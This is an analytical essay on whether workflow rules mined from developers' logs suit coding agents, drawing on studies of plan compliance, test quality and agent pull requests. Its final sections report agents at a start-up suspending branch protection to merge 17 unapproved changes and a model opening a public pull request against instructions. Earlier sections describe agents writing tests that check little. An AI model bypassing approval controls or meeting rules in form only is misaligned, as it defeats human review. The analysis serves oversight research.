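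## Whether developers' norms fit coding agents

Even if a team mines only people's work and filters out their bad habits, the remaining sequences of steps suited developers who read slowly, forget things and stop work each evening. An agent has different weaknesses, so a sequence that helps people may not help it. Rules mined from the events that the team's tools record also don't apply to the work between those events, which is most of what an agent does.

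### What happens before the pull request

Suppose the team with the ten pull requests gives an agent a bug report. A short run could look like this:

| Step | What happens | Event in the team's log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the bug report | none |
| 2 | It searches the code and opens the faulty function | none |
| 3 | It adds a line that prints a value, and runs the function | none |
| 4 | It writes a test for the bug and runs it, and the test fails | none |
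| 5 | It deletes the extra line and repairs the function | none |
| 6 | It runs the new test, then all the project's tests, and they pass | none |
| 7 | It commits everything at once and opens a pull request | commit, open |
| 8 | The server runs the tests | CI |
| 9 | A colleague approves the change | review |
| 10 | The agent merges it | merge |

The mined rules "CI before merge", "review before merge" and "CI before review" can check only steps 8 to 10. A program can't mine "reproduce the bug before you repair it" from this log, because the log has no label for either activity. The program also can't check "test before code", because the test and the repair are in the same commit.

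The team could instead apply a mined rule to the agent's own trace, which records all of these steps, but this could hold the agent to a stricter standard than the developers. Suppose developers commit the test before the code in 80% of cases, and the team applies "test before code" to the agent's individual edits. The agent breaks the rule at step 3, when it changes the function before any test exists. A developer who added the same line and deleted it before committing would leave no event, so the 80% doesn't measure how often developers would follow the rule in their individual edits.

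Real runs are usually longer than this one. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, counted the tool calls that agents made on 110 programming tasks. With similar scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools), GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8 calls per task and Claude Opus 5 averaged 47.6. The amount of work per call also varies, since one call can edit several files or start several test runs.

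To compare agents, Badertdinov and Golubev wrote a program that sorts calls into ten categories, such as searching, editing and testing. On a sample of 500 calls, it matched the consensus of six language models in 82.4% of the cases where the models agreed. The sample deliberately included rare and ambiguous commands, so the program may do better on ordinary ones. Still, an auditor who checks the order of single calls will probably get some false alarms because of wrong labels.

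### Which reasons for an order still apply

Developers put steps in a particular order to solve problems that an agent may not have. The table gives four examples for the case where an agent writes the code and a person reviews it.

| Order | Why people use it | Does the reason still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| CI before review | It spares the reviewer code that doesn't work | Yes, and reviewers have more to read |
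| Plan and reply before code | It prevents days of unwanted coding, and lets a colleague object | Coding costs less, but colleagues may still object |
| Claim an issue before starting | It keeps two people from fixing the same bug | Yes, especially if several agents work at once |
| Quick tests before slow ones | It spares the developer a long wait | Partly, since tests still cost computing time |

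Reviewers' attention seems to have become scarcer. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in that answer. But if agents produce more code for the same number of reviewers, an order of work that saves reviewers time matters more than before.

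There is less need to wait for CI before requesting a review if the reviewer is also an agent, because an agent doesn't get tired. In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Reviews also exist so that somebody else judges the change, which still matters here, and a second session of the same model may share the author's blind spots.

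In *Who Approved This?*, the two engineers at the fintech start-up both say their reviews of agents' work mattered when they tested a change against something outside the submitted code, such as real data or boundary values. One found a test that failed in three of five local runs although CI had passed. The same engineer saw little value in approving an unchanged proposal again after a routine branch update. The norm "review before merge" doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of review. The answers come from only two people, but they suggest a team should keep a narrower norm, under which a person checks the change against evidence the agent didn't supply.

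Order still matters in handovers, too. At the start-up, every agent session began with a written brief and ended with a written hand-off. A developer who takes over a colleague's half-finished change can ask what it was for, but a new agent session may have only the notes. The norm "write the hand-off before you stop" could therefore matter more for agents than for the people whose logs the team mined, and those logs may contain few examples of it.

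Writing and running tests uses tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, told the model Kimi K2 Thinking not to write new test files while it tried to fix 500 issues. It read 49.0% fewer tokens and solved 13 fewer issues than it did without that instruction. DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner read 32.9% fewer tokens and solved nine fewer issues. Neither drop in solved issues was statistically significant, but the data do not rule out a real loss. A team would have to decide whether the extra tests are worth the extra tokens, and developers' logs can't help with that because writing tests takes developers time rather than tokens.

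### How agents' pull requests reach a merge

Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, studied 29,585 pull requests involving five coding tools. They defined the possible phases in advance instead of mining them. A pull request starts as "created", may enter "review" and "revision", and ends merged or closed without a merge. Predefining the phases keeps the maps readable, but the maps can't contain a step the researchers didn't think of, such as an unwritten agreement on a plan.

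The probability that a pull request would move from one phase to another varied by tool. With GitHub Copilot's agent, 90.3% of new pull requests went to review. From there, 22.2% went to revision, and 95.5% of the revised ones returned to review. About half of the new pull requests from Devin (52.2%) and Cursor (51.3%) went to review. OpenAI's tools had 76.5% of theirs go straight to a merge, and Claude Code had 37.6%, though its sample had only 338 pull requests.

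Mining these logs separately would yield review as a norm for Copilot but not for OpenAI's tools, though the difference may come from the repositories where people use each tool. In 34 repositories with both kinds of tool, Chung and Hassan found that a person had approved 59.6% of merges involving OpenAI's tools or Claude Code, compared with 49.7% for the others. This reverses the earlier pattern and supports mining a project's own log instead of adopting a norm from agents' pull requests in general.

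The study also separates starting a pull request from approving it. Agents started at least 96% of the pull requests from Copilot, Devin and Cursor, but fewer than 0.1% of all pull requests were both started by an agent and approved by an automated account. People therefore seemed to keep control of merges.

That conclusion depends on how the researchers recognised an agent. They looked for accounts that GitHub marks as bots, or whose names contain words such as "copilot" or "devin", so they counted an agent using a person's account as a person. At the fintech start-up, 428 of the 657 pull requests associated with agents came from the technical lead's account with no marker. The share of human work in Chung and Hassan's data may therefore be too high, particularly for tools that work through developers' own accounts. Most of their data also come from April to September 2025, when coding agents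 were much less capable.

### Whether agents follow the plan

Specifying an agent's workflow is useful only if the agent follows it. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do, using 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold for fixing software issues. Its standard instructions give the agent a four-phase plan: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers ran four models with this plan, with no plan, and with versions that removed, added, reordered or repeated phases.

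They scored each run from 0 to 1 with

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur. Order is the largest share of planned phases that first occur in the right sequence. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases in the plan and the run combined, so it falls if the agent performs an unplanned phase.

The short run above shows how strict this is, since most developers would consider that run careful. Under the researchers' labelling rules, adding the temporary line at step 3 counts as a patch, so the test at step 4 comes too late to count as reproduction. Only three of the four phases remain, which makes coverage and order 0.75 each. Running the project's existing tests at step 6 is outside the plan and lowers fidelity to 4/5. The score is therefore (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.8)^(1/3), or about 0.77. Without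 the temporary line, it would be 0.93.

All four models solved fewer issues when the researchers removed the plan, so the instructions helped. The link between compliance and success within the standard setting was less consistent:

| Model | Compliance in successful runs, compared with failed ones | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | higher | 0.00001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | higher | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | higher | 0.60 |
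| GPT-5 mini | lower | 0.285 |

GPT-5 mini may be an exception because it adapted to the task. It often skipped reproduction on easy issues and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, where it was more likely to fail. An auditor who counted each skipped reproduction as a deviation would mostly flag easy issues.

Following the plan sometimes caused failures. Each model solved 11 to 34 issues without a plan that it didn't solve with one. Most of these differences came from chance variation between runs, but 4 to 16 per model remained after the researchers adjusted for that. In the cases they inspected, the agent had written a faulty test for the bug and then kept changing its patch, trying unsuccessfully to pass it. "Test before code" depends on a correct test, so an agent that can't write one may do better without the rule.

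A sensible extra step can also make an agent perform worse. Many developers run a project's existing tests before they change anything, to see whether something is already broken. When Liu and colleagues added this step, DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer issues. They suspect that the long test output distracted the model from finding the bug. A person can skim that output, so the problem wouldn't show up in a team's log.

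The agents did not always follow a new order of steps. When Devstral-small was told to patch first and reproduce the bug afterwards, it usually still reproduced the bug first. This is a problem for specifying agents from mined norms, because a mined order adds most when it differs from what the model would do anyway. Reminders may help, since repeating the standard plan every five steps improved the success rates of all four models. These models were small or older, and the best agents of late 2026 may follow instructions more reliably.

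### Different routes to the same result

Badertdinov and Golubev looked for workflow differences between agents with similar success rates. They analysed 143,209 runs from 125 combinations of model, scaffold and settings. They then formed 60 pairs of combinations that used the same scaffold and had success rates within one percentage point of each other on at least 50 shared tasks. They compared each pair on six measures, including the number of actions, the share of actions spent exploring the code and the number of test runs.

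Two sets of runs by the same agent also differ by chance. To estimate how much, the researchers repeatedly split each agent's runs into two halves and compared the halves:

| Measures that clearly differ | Two halves of one agent's runs | Two agents with similar success |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 30.5% | 100% |
| At least two | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least three | 0.8% | 96.7% |

Chance therefore can't explain most of the differences. Two agents with similar success rates might still solve different tasks, but the researchers also describe tasks that both agents solved in every attempt. On one of these, from an astronomy project, Claude Opus 5 averaged 69.8 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 20.2. In the runs the researchers print, after their last edits, Opus tested the changed part, ran the full set of tests and looked at the changed files, while Sol ran only one targeted test.

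If a team mined the norm "run all the tests before submitting" from Opus's runs, Sol's runs would violate it. Both agents solved the task in all five of their runs, so the benchmark results are no reason to prefer either workflow. Running all the tests might still be worthwhile in a project where a change often breaks something elsewhere, but a person would have to argue for that.

Even a single model's workflow can change with its settings. When the researchers raised Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from low to extra-high, the share of runs in which it inspected its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%, while the number of test runs hardly changed. A program that mined the agent's traces before and after would find a new "norm", even though only the reasoning effort setting had changed.

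Agents' traces may still show which instructions an agent needs. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares an agent's successful and failed runs, finds features of its output that distinguish them, and adds corrections to its instructions. This raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on a set of research tasks. The corrections address the agent's own mistakes, which developers' logs don't contain. But they can only improve whatever result the team measures, which may not include respect for colleagues' expectations.

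### Meeting a rule in form only

A rule about the order of activities checks only that an activity with the right name happened at the right time, so an agent can satisfy "test before merge" with a test that checks nothing. A useful test contains assertions, statements that make the test fail if a condition is false. A test file that only prints values will pass as long as the program runs, even if every value is wrong.

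Chen and colleagues counted the print statements and assertions in test files that agents wrote while fixing issues. All five models in this comparison wrote more print statements than assertions. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 20.0 print statements and 5.1 assertions per solved issue. Printing a value is a normal way to find out what a program does, so the agents weren't necessarily pretending to test. But an event log would record each file as a test.

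They also asked GPT-5.2 to write at least one new test file for every issue. It did so for 478 of the 500 issues, up from 12 without the instruction. The total number of issues it solved stayed at 359, with 27 gained and 27 lost, and it wrote 19.8% more tokens. The new tests might still have been useful to later developers.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) checked agents' tests more directly, by replacing working code with a broken version and running the tests again. The tests often still passed. In one example, the broken version of a function that should change a mailbox did nothing. A good test would fail because the mailbox still held three messages instead of one, but the agent's tests gave the same results for both versions.

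People write weak tests too. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared tests written by agents and by people in open-source projects and found agents only somewhat more likely to use weak assertions. Either group can therefore satisfy a mined rule about testing with tests that check little. The risk is greater when a team rewards agents for following the rule, or if agents copy accepted cheats from each other, as in Vaid's experiments.

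A better rule would require the new test to fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, as at steps 4 and 6 of the short run. That would rule out a file that only prints values. A test could meet this rule and still check the wrong thing, but an agent would be less likely to meet it by accident. The team's log contains neither of these test runs, so somebody would have to write the rule and check the agent's trace against it.

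### Acts that are missing from developers' logs

Agents sometimes attempt things that a team's developers have never done, so the log yields no rule against them. A rule learned from the log can also favour the wrong action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to post its results only to Slack but opened a public pull request because the repository's instructions called for one.

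An incident at the fintech start-up shows what a norm mined from developers' logs would have missed. The agents used the technical lead's account, which could suspend the rule that someone other than the author must approve a change. On 29 September 2026, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Over the next two days, during a recorded security emergency, scripts repeatedly suspended the protection for one merge at a time. Transcripts show that agents issued the commands.

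By 2 October, 17 changes had entered protected branches without prior approval. Colleagues later approved 13 of them but never the other four. *Who Approved This?* classifies all 17 as violations made under deliberate exceptions, so the agents may have been doing what the lead wanted, but the records don't establish who decided on the exceptions.

Whether mining would have flagged these merges depends on when the team did it:

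| Period in 2026 | Merges | Approved before merging | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July to 27 September | 391 | 127 | 32% |
| 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 69% |
| 3 to 16 October | 273 | 273 | 100% |

On 28 September, the day before the script removed the approval requirement, "approval before merge" had a support of only 0.32, so a miner with a threshold of 0.5 would have discarded the rule. It would have kept "passing tests before merge", which held in 97% of the earlier merges, but that rule would have flagged only four merges on 1 October. By mid-October, the approval rule had a support of 0.61 over the whole period, so a miner would have found it and flagged the 17 merges about two weeks late. It would also have flagged more than 260 merges from before the team began working under the rule.

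A person can write such a rule before the log supports it. The company did, and its team began working under the rule on 28 September. The study identified the violations by comparing the merges with this rule. Even the written rule has a gap, because it accepts the 71 later merges whose only approval came from an agent.

Changing the protection itself was the more serious act, and no rule about pull requests would have recorded it. The company's GitHub plan didn't include access to the organisation's audit log, so the history of those changes had to come from a change log and the agents' transcripts. According to the paper, people shared accounts and bypassed controls long before agents did, but agents use these weaknesses much more often. The paper recommends giving agents their own accounts and letting only people change the protection settings. Agents then couldn't remove the requirement,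 whatever order of steps the team had mined.
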